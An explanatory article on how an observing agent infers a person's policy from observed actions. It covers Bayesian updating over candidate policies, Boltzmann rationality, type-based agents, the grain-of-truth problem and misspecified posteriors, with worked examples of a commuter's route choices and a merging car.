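# Inferring human policies from observed actions when agent and human models differ

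## What does it mean to infer a person's policy from their actions?

Inferring a person's policy means using a record of what they did in various situations to work out the rule by which they choose their actions. Artificial agents face this problem whenever they work close to people. A robot arm that a disabled user steers with a joystick can help only if it estimates which object the user is reaching for, and a self-driving car trying to merge must predict whether the driver behind will make room. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the idea to the beginnings of game theory and to a 1951 procedure called fictitious play, in which each player models the other by counting how often the other has made each move.

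The observer is the artificial agent that watches the person act. Most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions the observer starts with, because actions alone never identify a single policy.

### States, actions and policies

Suppose a person walks to work every morning, and the observer is a navigation app on their phone. At a junction a few streets from home, they can turn left along the river or right through the market.

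A state is the situation in which the person chooses, such as being at the junction on a rainy weekday. An action is what they do there, such as turning left. Each action leads to a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance (the next crossing may be closed). The history is the sequence of states and actions so far, and is all the evidence the app has.

A policy, also called a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, "go left with probability 0.8 when dry and 0.3 when wet" is a policy for the junction, and a full policy also covers every other corner of the town. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022), which uses the example of a person choosing among three routes to work, lets the probabilities depend only on the current state. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy,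 2015) lets them depend on the whole history, so a policy can also describe people who alternate between routes or learn as they go. Game theorists call one complete candidate behaviour for another agent a type.

A policy can assign probabilities to a person's actions even if the person does not choose at random. The person may have reasons for their choice at the junction that are not in the app's data, such as a letter to post, and the 0.8 then reflects the observer's ignorance of those reasons.

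A reward function represents what a person wants by assigning numerical scores to outcomes or actions. For this commuter, it might subtract one point for every minute of walking and add two for a view of the river. A policy describes what the person does, and an observer can have a good account of someone's policy but a poor account of their reward function, or the reverse.

The policy set is the set of candidate policies to which the observer gives some probability. According to Albrecht and colleagues, an expert can write these candidates down, a program can generate them from the task description, or a learning method can extract them from past data. Most methods rely on the shared-policy-set assumption that the set contains the policy the person follows.

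### Predicting, identifying and explaining

An observer can ask what the person will do tomorrow, which policy they follow, or what they want. The observer can be right about one of these and wrong about another, but writers often conflate them because one calculation can produce an answer to all three.

An observer can predict a player's actions well without knowing the player's policy. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with a game in which both players repeatedly choose between actions C and D. The observer considers two types for the other player. Both types choose C as long as the observer chose C in the previous round. If the observer chose D, one type switches to D forever with probability 0.1 and the other does so with probability 0.5. Suppose the observer tries D and the other player switches immediately. Both types would now always choose D, so the observer's predictions are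 perfect, but no later action can help it tell the types apart. If it initially considered the types equally likely, it will assign the second type a probability of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, for the rest of the game.

Knowing a person's policy is also not enough to determine what they want. Someone who turns left every morning may want to take the shortest route, walk by the river, or avoid a former colleague who works in the market. Their policy on ordinary mornings is the same in each case, but the differences matter when something changes. If the city closes the river path, the person who wanted a short walk and the person who wanted to be near the water will go different ways. Two people can also want the same thing but follow different policies because one of them has never discovered a shortcut.

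Some methods predict a person's actions without inferring what the person wants. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways for a simulated self-driving car to model the human driver beside it. One treats the driver as a black box and fits a neural network to recorded driving. The other assumes that the driver is maximising a reward function based on forward progress, distance to other cars, staying in lane and so on, and estimates the unknown weights from the same kind of data. Estimating a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Both models predict what the driver will do, but only the reward model also offers an explanation, which depends on the assumption that drivers maximise something.

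*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) separates goal, policy and actions in its model of a person with a household assistant. The person has a goal, works out a policy for reaching it, and then acts (and sometimes speaks) according to that policy. In one test, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives without saying how many. The assistant uses the plates and the request to infer a joint probability distribution over goals and policies.

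### Bayes' rule over policies

The standard tool for this backward reasoning is Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each candidate policy before seeing any actions. For each candidate it then computes the likelihood, the probability that policy gives to the actions the person took. If π is a policy and h the history, the posterior, meaning the observer's probability for π after seeing h, is

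P(π | h) = P(h | π) · P(π) / Σ P(h | π′) · P(π′)

where the sum runs over every policy π′ in the policy set. In the form most authors use, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each observed action: the probability the policy gave to that action at that moment.

Suppose the app considers two policies for the junction. Under policy A the person turns left with probability 0.8, and under policy B with probability 0.4. The app gives each a prior of one half. Over three mornings the person turns left twice, then right.

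| Actions so far | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Posterior of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| left | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| left, left | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.80 |
| left, left, right | 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096 | 0.57 |

The last figure is 0.128/(0.128 + 0.096), since the equal priors cancel. One right turn offsets most of the evidence for A from two left turns, because a right turn is three times as probable under B as under A, while a left turn is only twice as probable under A as under B.

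The app can predict the fourth morning without choosing between the two policies. It averages their probabilities of left, weighted by their posteriors: 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.4 ≈ 0.63.

With this little data, the prior still matters a lot. The three mornings favour A over B by only 4 to 3. If the app's prior had made B four times as probable as A, its posterior after the same walks would favour B by 3 to 1. A third candidate, under which the person always turns left, would have been the most probable after two mornings, but its posterior would have dropped to zero on the third, and no later walks could have raised it.

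### Why several policies fit the same actions

A and B make different predictions for every morning, but candidate policies often make the same predictions for everything the observer has seen. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a user steering a robot arm towards one of two bottles, one ahead to the left and the other ahead to the right. The user pushes the arm straight up the middle. A policy for reaching the left bottle and its mirror image for the right bottle give that movement the same probability, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior equals the prior. An observer that started at one half for each bottle stays there, however much further the arm moves up the middle.

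The observer may still predict the next few centimetres very well in the meantime, but it cannot tell which bottle the user wants, and it needs to know that to help.

How long a person's goal stays ambiguous depends on the layout of the place. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures this with worst case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps a person can take along a shortest path to their goal before the path rules out every other goal. In its example, passengers enter an airport hall at one point and head for a domestic gate or an international one. A passenger can walk four steps straight up before having to turn, so the measure is 4. One well-placed barrier reduces it to 0, so the first step reveals the destination, without making either walk longer. *Solving Navigation-Based Goal Recognition Design Problems with Action Graphs* (Harman and Simoens) applies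 the same measure to a smart house, where a person may make the same three moves first whether they are going to the coffee machine or the fridge. Both calculations assume that people take shortest paths, so the goal can stay ambiguous for longer if someone wanders.

This kind of ambiguity usually fades as the person gets closer to the goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) tests a Bayesian method that infers which target a computer cursor is heading for. On 194 trajectories not used for fitting, the method picked the right target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters.

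More observations don't always reduce the uncertainty. If the app only sees dry mornings, a policy of always going left and a policy of going left except in the rain predict the same actions, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes from its prior value. Even after predicting a thousand dry mornings correctly, the app knows no more about what the person does in the rain than it did at the start.

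### Boltzmann rationality

Writing out candidate policies by hand is feasible for one junction. For a whole town, or a kitchen, the observer needs a way to generate them, and the usual way is to start from what a person might want and derive how they would then act. People do not always pick the best option, so the derivation has to allow for mistakes. Boltzmann rationality is the model in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

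P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a in state s and continue from there, and the sum is over all available actions a′. The rationality coefficient β ≥ 0 sets how strongly differences in Q affect the choice.

Suppose the river route takes 10 minutes, the market route takes 12, and the reward is minus one per minute. The values then differ by 2. With β at 0, the person ignores the difference and turns left half the time. The probability of turning left rises to 0.73 with β at 0.5 and 0.98 with β at 2, and it approaches 1 as β grows without limit. For any fixed β above zero, mistakes that lose more reward are less likely than those that lose less, which is a large part of the model's appeal.

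Laidlaw and Dragan state the model for whole trajectories instead of single actions, with the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of β times its total reward. They trace the idea to Luce's work in 1959. The model also applies to behaviour other than movement, such as the judgements used to train language models in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers, and the same formula gives the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the model as the standard one for human decision-making, but proposes varying β between comparisons according to how reliable each judgement is expected to be.

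The formula is convenient, but there are also principled arguments for it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews two. The first is that, among all the distributions that match certain constraints drawn from the observed behaviour, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. The second derives the formula by assuming that a person has to spend effort to find out which option is best and stops before they are certain. Neither argument shows that people actually behave this way, and the paper also calls for richer models.

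An observer cannot work out β from choices alone, because choices constrain only the product of β and the differences in value. If the app counted half-minutes instead of minutes, every difference in value would double, and halving β would give the same probabilities. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning a case where the observer already knows what the options are worth to the person.

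Once β has a value, each reward function on the observer's list yields a policy, so an observer who uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's policy also infers what the person wants. But the conclusions about wants then depend on the formula, which treats every departure from the best option as a random slip and so handles habits badly.

### The policies an observer leaves out

Dragan's talk slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, show the general situation as a few overlapping shapes. The largest contains all possible policies. In a town with thirty junctions and two turns at each, there are more than a billion deterministic policies, and infinitely many if probabilities are allowed. The policies that people follow occupy a much smaller region inside this shape, since hardly anyone, for example, picks a turn at random at thirty junctions every morning.

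Whoever designs the observer has to choose the set of policies the observer considers without knowing which policies people actually follow. A set of Boltzmann policies covers some of them. Adding policies for people who misjudge how long the routes take, or who plan only one street ahead, would cover more, but some may still be missing.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the observer's predictions eventually become correct if the person follows one fixed policy in the set and the observer's prior rules out no candidate. If the person's policy is outside the set, the observer's model is misspecified, meaning that no candidate matches what produces the actions. Applying Bayes' rule does not by itself reveal this, because the rule divides by the total over the policy set, so the posteriors add up to one whether the best candidate describes the person well or is only the least bad.

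## What does an observer gain by assuming that the person's policy is in its set?

The assumption guarantees that the observer's predictions about a person with one fixed policy eventually become correct. The observer doesn't need to know which candidate policy is right, and it can start out considering the right one very unlikely.

Albrecht and colleagues write the shared-policy-set assumption as

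Θ⁺ ⊆ Θ*

where Θ⁺ contains the true types, meaning those the person may actually have, and Θ* contains the types the observer considers. The observer may consider any number of wrong types as well. There is a set on the left because the formula also covers people who change type as they go. For a person with a single policy π, it reduces to π ∈ Θ*.

### From Bayesian games to type-based agents

The economist John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 to analyse games in which players lack information about each other, such as each other's payoffs. A probability distribution assigns each player a type, which determines their payoffs and behaviour. Harsanyi assumed that everyone knows the possible types and the distribution, so nobody can meet a type they had not considered. Albrecht and colleagues, citing a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, write that the controversy at the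 time was over whether players could know the true distribution in advance.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, did without that shared knowledge. Their players play the same game infinitely many times. Each starts with private beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and chooses a strategy that maximises their own expected payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if these beliefs are compatible with the players' actual strategies, everyone eventually predicts the rest of the game accurately. Play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

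AI researchers adopted the method to help an agent they control finish its task among others whose behaviour is unknown, whether or not the group reaches an equilibrium. They also don't assume that the other agents reason about types, so their version suits an observer of people better than Harsanyi's does, but the observer's list of types must still include the right one.

### How a type-based agent chooses its actions

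Albrecht and colleagues use an algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination to describe type-based agents in general. It is named partly after Richard Bellman, whose equation defines an action's value as its immediate payoff plus the best that can follow.

The agent starts with a list of types and updates its posterior over them after every observed action. Then it computes an expected payoff for each action a of its own:

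E(a) = Σ P(θ | h) · Σ π_θ(b | h) · U(a, b)

The first sum runs over the types θ and the second over the person's possible actions b. π_θ(b | h) is the probability of b under type θ after history h. U(a, b) is what the agent receives when it takes a and the person takes b, plus the discounted value of acting optimally from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest E and breaks ties at random.

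Suppose a self-driving car is deciding whether to merge in front of another driver. It models the driver as either courteous or assertive, with a prior probability of one half for each. At each opportunity, a courteous driver makes room with probability 0.9 and an assertive driver with probability 0.2. Merging is worth 1 if the driver makes room and −5 if not, and waiting is worth 0. The car looks only one move ahead.

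| Times the driver has made room | Posterior of courteous | Probability of room next time | Expected payoff of merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −1.70 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.77 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

The car waits twice and then merges. It is still unsure which type it faces, but the average over both types now favours going.

A car that plans several moves ahead might instead edge towards the lane line, because the two types would react differently and seeing the reaction would improve its later choices. The formula needs no separate rule for exploring, since U includes what the agent would believe after each possible response. Albrecht and colleagues point out that this works only if the true type is on the list. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of moves the agent looks ahead, so practical versions stop at a fixed depth or sample some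 of the possible futures.

### The convergence theorem

Albrecht and colleagues extend Kalai and Lehrer's result on prediction to this setting. They call the usual posterior, whose likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions, the product posterior. Besides Θ⁺ ⊆ Θ*, the theorem requires that the person keeps one type throughout and that every candidate has a positive prior. Then for any ε > 0 there is a time t such that, at every later time τ,

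(1 − ε) · P_obs(H^∞ | H^τ) ≤ P_true(H^∞ | H^τ) ≤ (1 + ε) · P_obs(H^∞ | H^τ)

H^τ is the history up to τ, and H^∞ is a full continuation of it that has positive true probability. P_obs is the probability the observer gives to that continuation, and P_true is its true probability. If ε is 0.01, the true probability is within one per cent of the observer's. The inequality applies to the entire future, so it is much stronger than a bound on the next action alone.

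Kalai and Lehrer had proved this for a game repeated under unchanging conditions. To cover changing conditions, Albrecht and colleagues add an imaginary player whose moves are the changes. For example, a crossing that closes on the way to work counts as a move by this player.

If the person's policy is in the observer's set, there is a lower bound on the probability the observer gives to a whole record of actions. That probability is an average of the record's probability under each candidate policy, weighted by the candidates' priors, so it is at least w times the record's probability under the true policy, where w is the true policy's prior. The bound holds however long the record gets.

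With ten equally likely candidates, w is 0.1, so the ratio of the observer's total to the true policy's total cannot fall below a tenth. The ratio starts at 1 and halves each time the observer gives an action half the probability that the true policy gives it. It can halve three times in a row, to an eighth, but a fourth halving would break the bound. Before the ratio can halve again, the observer must give some actions more probability than the true policy does.

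The same argument limits the observer's total error in KL divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. The expected divergence between the true policy and the observer's predictions, summed over all rounds, is at most ln(1/w). This bound is 2.3 for ten equally likely candidates and 13.8 for a million. The second set is a hundred thousand times larger but its bound is only six times larger, so the main drawback of a large set is the computation it requires.

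The theorem does not specify how long convergence takes. In experiments with 78 simple two-player games, Albrecht and colleagues gave the agent ten candidate types, always including the true one. The agent often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. Many of the candidates had been evolved using a procedure that rewarded dissimilarity, which makes them easier to tell apart. Identifying the true type among nearly identical commuters would take much longer.

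Even in these favourable conditions, the prior had lasting effects on the agent's payoffs. Different priors led the agent to open the game differently, and the other player adapted to those opening moves, so the game had already developed differently by the time the agent knew the other player's type. When the agent planned further ahead, this effect was sometimes smaller and sometimes worse.

### Absolute continuity and the grain of truth

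Kalai and Lehrer's condition is slightly weaker than having the true policy in the set. They require absolute continuity, which means that any set of possible histories with positive probability under the players' real strategies must also have positive probability under each player's beliefs. According to *Belief Learning*, a reference article on learning in games, it is enough for each player to give the opponent's actual strategy a positive probability, however small. Kalai and Lehrer call this a grain of truth.

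The navigation app from the previous section can lack a grain of truth and still satisfy absolute continuity. Suppose the person always turns left with probability 0.8. The app has no candidate policy that matches this, so there is no grain of truth, but it has one that gives 0.5 for the first week and 0.8 from then on. Absolute continuity holds because the two policies differ only for a week and neither rules out anything the other allows. The app's predictions will therefore converge.

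A candidate that always gives a left turn probability 0.79 does not satisfy the condition. The person's share of left turns will almost certainly approach 0.8, and this candidate gives that outcome probability zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it, although 0.79 would be close enough for most purposes.

Absolute continuity isn't necessary for good predictions, either. The app could spread its prior evenly over every probability of turning left between 0 and 1. It would give zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 0.8, yet its forecasts would still approach 0.8. After n mornings with L left turns, this app predicts left with probability (L + 1)/(n + 2), which is a version of fictitious play, the counting procedure from 1951. An observer with a continuous prior can therefore predict well without giving the person's exact policy positive probability, as long as that policy has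 the form that the prior covers.

### What correct predictions leave unsettled

An observer can make perfect predictions without ever learning the type, as in the earlier game where both candidates end up choosing D forever. The guarantee also covers only the course the game actually takes, as *Belief Learning* points out, so a player's beliefs about how the opponent would respond to something else may stay badly wrong forever. A car that never edges towards the lane line may predict the next driver's speed very well but be unable to predict whether that driver would let it in. This matters for any observer that watches first and intervenes later.

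People who switch between policies cause a different problem. Albrecht and colleagues consider a player with two types, one that always chooses action A and another that always chooses B. Before each round, a fair coin toss decides which type the player has. Both types are in the observer's set, so Θ⁺ ⊆ Θ* holds. But once the player has chosen both actions, each type has assigned probability zero to an action that occurred, so both likelihoods are zero. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, and the product posterior is undefined from then on.

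We can also describe this failure as a missing policy. The player's record comes from choosing A with probability one half, and the observer's set contains both of the player's types but not that policy. If the observer had included that policy, the product posterior would have settled on it. A designer who expects people to switch can therefore add policies that switch, though there may be very many ways to do so.

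Albrecht and colleagues propose another remedy, the sum posterior, in which the likelihood adds the probabilities of the observed actions. If the player chooses A 52 times in 100 rounds, the two likelihoods are 52 and 48. With equal priors, the posteriors are 0.52 and 0.48, and both approach the correct answer of one half as the game goes on. However, the sum posterior can fail for a player who never switches.

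Suppose one type always chooses A, the other chooses A or B with equal probability, and the player always has the first type. Each round adds 1 to the first type's likelihood and 0.5 to the second's, so the posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3 after any number of rounds, when they should be 1 and 0. The observer therefore keeps predicting A with probability 0.83 instead of 1. The product posterior would give the first type more than 0.999 after ten rounds.

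The sum posterior is sure to identify the correct type if two averages fall to zero: the overlap between types, meaning how far they give probability to the same observed actions, and the randomness of their choices. In the example, these stay at 0.75 and 0.5. Albrecht and colleagues recommend sets with little overlap, partly because near-duplicates waste computation. Such sets are hard to build for human behaviour, where plausible policies often agree. The app's two earlier candidates, for instance, turn left with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. If the person follows the first, its sum posterior levels off at about 0.61.

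When there are several people, their actions may also depend on each other. If two housemates never cook on the same evening, separate posteriors can correctly predict how often each one cooks and still assign probability to evenings when both do. Albrecht and colleagues handle this with a posterior over combinations of types. It can learn such patterns under the same two conditions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people.

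Some types also have adjustable parameters, such as how often a person tries something at random. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) keep one current estimate of the parameters for each type and assume that the true type is among them. The observer can still rule out the true type. If the current estimate is that the person never tries something at random, but they do so half the time, their first random action has probability zero under the true type with that estimate. The type's posterior then falls to zero and stays there, even if a later estimate would have been correct. Using very small probabilities in place of zeros prevents this.

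### When the person is also modelling the observer

Someone who works beside a robot will form expectations about it and adapt to it. Their policy then depends on how they model the robot, so the robot's set has to include the policies of people who reason about the robot's reasoning.

No set of policies can cover everyone. Suppose the navigation app displays its forecast each morning, and a commuter reads it and takes whichever route it rates less likely. However long the app learns, it never assigns a probability above one half to the route the commuter takes. For every forecasting rule, there is a policy that defeats it in this way. A person would struggle to compute a complicated forecast in their head, but if the app displays it, they only have to read it.

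In game theory, the grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. Players who choose from such a set can all give positive probability to the others' actual strategies.

Kalai and Lehrer give a small set with this property for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. A player following any strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, but switches permanently to defection if anyone defects earlier. A player who expects the opponent to follow one of these strategies has no reason to cooperate after a defection, since the opponent never will again. Before that, the best plan is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and every such plan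 is already in the set.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is enough to break this arrangement. The best response to the enlarged set is no longer in the set.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this difficulty arises in many repeated games. If players hold sufficiently diverse beliefs and optimise against them, each will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. For example, suppose each player believes that the other's next move depends only on the last three rounds. To learn how the opponent reacts to each three-round pattern, a player has to keep track of many more than three rounds. The player's own moves then depend on that longer record, so the opponent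 has ruled out the strategy the player is using.

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that, for a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy three conditions at once:

- Players learn to predict each other whenever both use strategies that the other anticipated.
- The anticipated strategies are rich enough to include certain variations on each one.
- Each player's anticipated strategies include a best response to that player's own beliefs.

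Learning can still succeed. *Belief Learning* notes that variants of fictitious play converge in many games even though a player who uses them follows a strategy that the model excludes. Nachbar's result rules out one justification for the shared-policy-set assumption, namely that a designer can include a broad and natural family of strategies and trust that rational opponents will belong to it.

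### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a much larger set that solves the problem. Two programs that predict each other by simulation never finish, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. Leike and colleagues instead let programs consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that reports whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. That program may consult the oracle too.

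The oracle answers at random when the probability is exactly p. This avoids a contradiction when a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

The set consists of every policy that a randomised program can compute with the oracle's help. This includes all ordinary computable policies, as well as best responses to beliefs over the set itself. No program can compute the oracle exactly, but one can produce guesses that converge to its answers. However, nobody can tell when a guess is good enough. The construction proves that mutually consistent beliefs are possible, but it does not give designers a method they can install in a robot.

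Leike and colleagues also show that a grain of truth does not guarantee good actions when players have to learn the rules of the game. Their example uses matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. The first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads and so wins only a third of the time. The second player could easily do better, but it believes that showing tails would very probably mean earning nothing ever again. It therefore never tries tails and never learns that this belief is wrong.

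Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that agents that sample from their set this way come arbitrarily close to best responses, with probability approaching 1.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and simply maximise expected payoff. They supply the missing proof, and its key step is to construct a single strategy, itself in the set, that gives every other strategy in the set at least some fixed share of its probability. A player who uses this strategy to forecast each opponent has a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's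 theorem applies.

Nachbar's result does not apply to Wyeth and colleagues' set of policies. The result also requires each randomised policy to have a deterministic counterpart in the set that takes only actions the randomised policy makes reasonably likely, and the oracle's random answers produce policies with no such counterpart.

They also address a 2001 result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who added small random amounts to the players' payoffs. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, and the added amounts almost never leave them equal. The players therefore stop randomising. If they could predict each other, they would exploit it, so they fail to learn to do so. The oracle construction excludes arbitrary changes to the payoffs because it allows only a countable set of possibilities. The oracle can also make the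 two expected payoffs exactly equal.

*Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that infra-Bayesianism could relax the requirement. In this theory, an agent can hold partial models, so it doesn't need a complete and correct description of its opponent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions and everyone else's. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent, and the grain of truth is a positive prior for the universe the agent inhabits. An agent can then treat its own choices as evidence about others who resemble it. If two identical copies play the prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to choose as it does, so both cooperate. When an observer uses this kind of inference to predict a person, it is reliable only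 to the extent that the observer resembles the person.

Wyeth and colleagues think some version of the grain-of-truth property might be a reasonable assumption for humans, because people have roughly comparable computing power and have to stop reasoning about each other at some point. But the proofs require all players to use the same oracle, which they find hard to justify. They speculate that members of a common culture might share something similar. A robot and its user have no obvious equivalent, so a designer who expects the user to adapt must include adaptive policies in the set without a proof that the right one is there.

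## What happens to the inference when the person's policy is outside the set?

Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, and as the record of actions grows, nearly all the probability usually ends up on the candidate closest to the person's behaviour. The observer can therefore become almost certain of a policy that the person does not follow.

A posterior only ranks the candidates against each other, so this certainty does not show that the policy is right. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) suggests reading a posterior as the probability that a model is the most useful one in the family. On that reading, a probability very close to one means only that the model "seems less useless than the rest".

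### The nearest wrong policy

The closest candidate, for this purpose, is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true policy. Suppose a person turns left with probability p, and a candidate policy gives left turns the probability q. The divergence per action, in units called nats, is

D = p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch why D decides the outcome between two candidates. They divide both likelihoods by the likelihood of the true policy, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Over a long record, the logarithm of each divided likelihood falls by about D per action. After n actions, the posterior odds of candidate 1 against candidate 2 are therefore roughly

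prior odds · exp(n · (D₂ − D₁))

Since n multiplies the difference, even a small advantage in divergence eventually produces enormous odds.

Take the navigation app again. The person turns left on 60% of mornings, but the app considers only two policies, one with 90% left turns and one with 20%, and starts with equal priors. The divergences are

D(90%) = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311

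D(20%) = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.382

The log-odds in favour of the 90% policy grow by about 0.071 per morning on average. After 100 mornings the expected log-odds are about 7.07, which corresponds to odds of 1,200 to 1 in favour of a policy that is wrong by 30 percentage points.

Learning has made the app's predictions worse. Before the first morning, it averaged the two candidates and predicted a left turn with probability 0.55, only 5 points off the true 0.6. After 100 mornings, it predicts 0.9. Keeping a weight of 4/7 on the 90% policy would have given exactly 0.6, but Bayes' rule assumes that one candidate is the person's fixed policy, so the weights do not settle on a mixture.

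The policy nearest in KL divergence can also differ from the one nearest in percentage points. If the person turns left on 57% of mornings, they are 33 points from the 90% policy and 37 points from the 20% policy. But the divergence is 0.367 for the 90% policy and 0.330 for the 20% policy, so the app's probability for the 20% policy approaches 1. That policy mostly turns right, although the person usually turns left. KL divergence heavily penalises a candidate that gives a low probability to something that happens often, and the 90% policy gives only a 10% probability to right turns, which happen on 43% of mornings.

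### When the posterior settles

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave the classical version of this result. Under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on the set of best available approximations to the truth, which Berk calls the asymptotic carrier. If this set contains more than one candidate, the posterior may keep moving between them forever.

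The conditions are mild for a short list of fixed policies. The nearest candidate needs a positive prior and a finite divergence, and the long-run averages have to converge. Infinite sets need stronger conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version for independent observations that requires enough prior probability close to the nearest candidate and limits how complex the set can be. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show through examples that the usual condition on the prior is not enough.

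*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) explains why the posterior may never concentrate on the policy with the smallest divergence if the set is too flexible. Suppose that for every possible record of actions, the set contains a candidate that repeats that record over and over. Some candidate then always fits the person's past actions perfectly. That candidate will soon fail to predict the next action, but by then another one fits the longer record. To prevent this, the prior has to exclude such candidates or give them very little probability.

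The result also fails if every candidate gives probability zero to something the person does. All the divergences may then be infinite, and Shalizi's methods don't help in that case.

The observer's predictions suffer little if the set contains a policy close to the person's. Shalizi proves that the smallest divergence from the person's policy in the set limits how far the observer's predictions can stay from the true probabilities in the long run. In the previous section's example, the person turns left 80% of the time and the candidate policy turns left 79% of the time. The convergence theorem for correct sets doesn't cover this case, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

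### Certainty arrives before reliability

The odds of 1,200 to 1 apply if the person turns left on exactly 60 of the 100 mornings. Changing one right turn to a left turn multiplies the odds by 36, because a left turn is 4.5 times as probable under the 90% policy as under the 20% policy, and a right turn is 8 times as probable under the 20% policy.

| Left turns in 100 mornings | Posterior odds |
| --- | --- |
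| 55 | 52,000 to 1 for the 20% policy |
| 58 | about even |
| 60 | 1,200 to 1 for the 90% policy |
| 65 | 71 billion to 1 for the 90% policy |

If someone's true rate is 60%, the count is 60 or more about 54% of the time, and the app then assigns the 90% policy a probability above 99.9%. About 24% of the time the count is 56 or less, and the app assigns the 20% policy a probability above 99.9%. The app could therefore observe the same person in spring and autumn and reach opposite conclusions, each with near certainty.

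Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this behaviour because Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees often assigned probabilities close to 1 to conflicting trees. In their simplest example, a fair coin is compared with two wrong models, one with 40% heads and the other with 60%. The two are equally far from the truth, and the tosses contain no information about which is better, so ideally each would have a posterior probability near one half. But after 1,000 tosses, one model's posterior probability is above 0.99 in 73% of datasets, and after a million tosses in more than 99%. Each model is favoured half the time.

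Yang and Zhu then replace the 40% model with a 42% model. This is slightly nearer the truth than the 60% model, so its posterior must eventually approach 1. After 1,000 tosses, however, the 60% model still has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of such a result stays above 1% for more than 11,600 tosses. For a commuter observed once each morning, that would take over thirty years. The problem does not arise if both models err in the same direction, as with 40% and 42%.

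*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) reports similar behavior with real data. It re-examines nine versions of a standard macroeconomic model, one of which had a published posterior probability of 0.99. When the data were resampled 1,000 times, some version had a posterior above 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but the most probable version varied among five of the nine.

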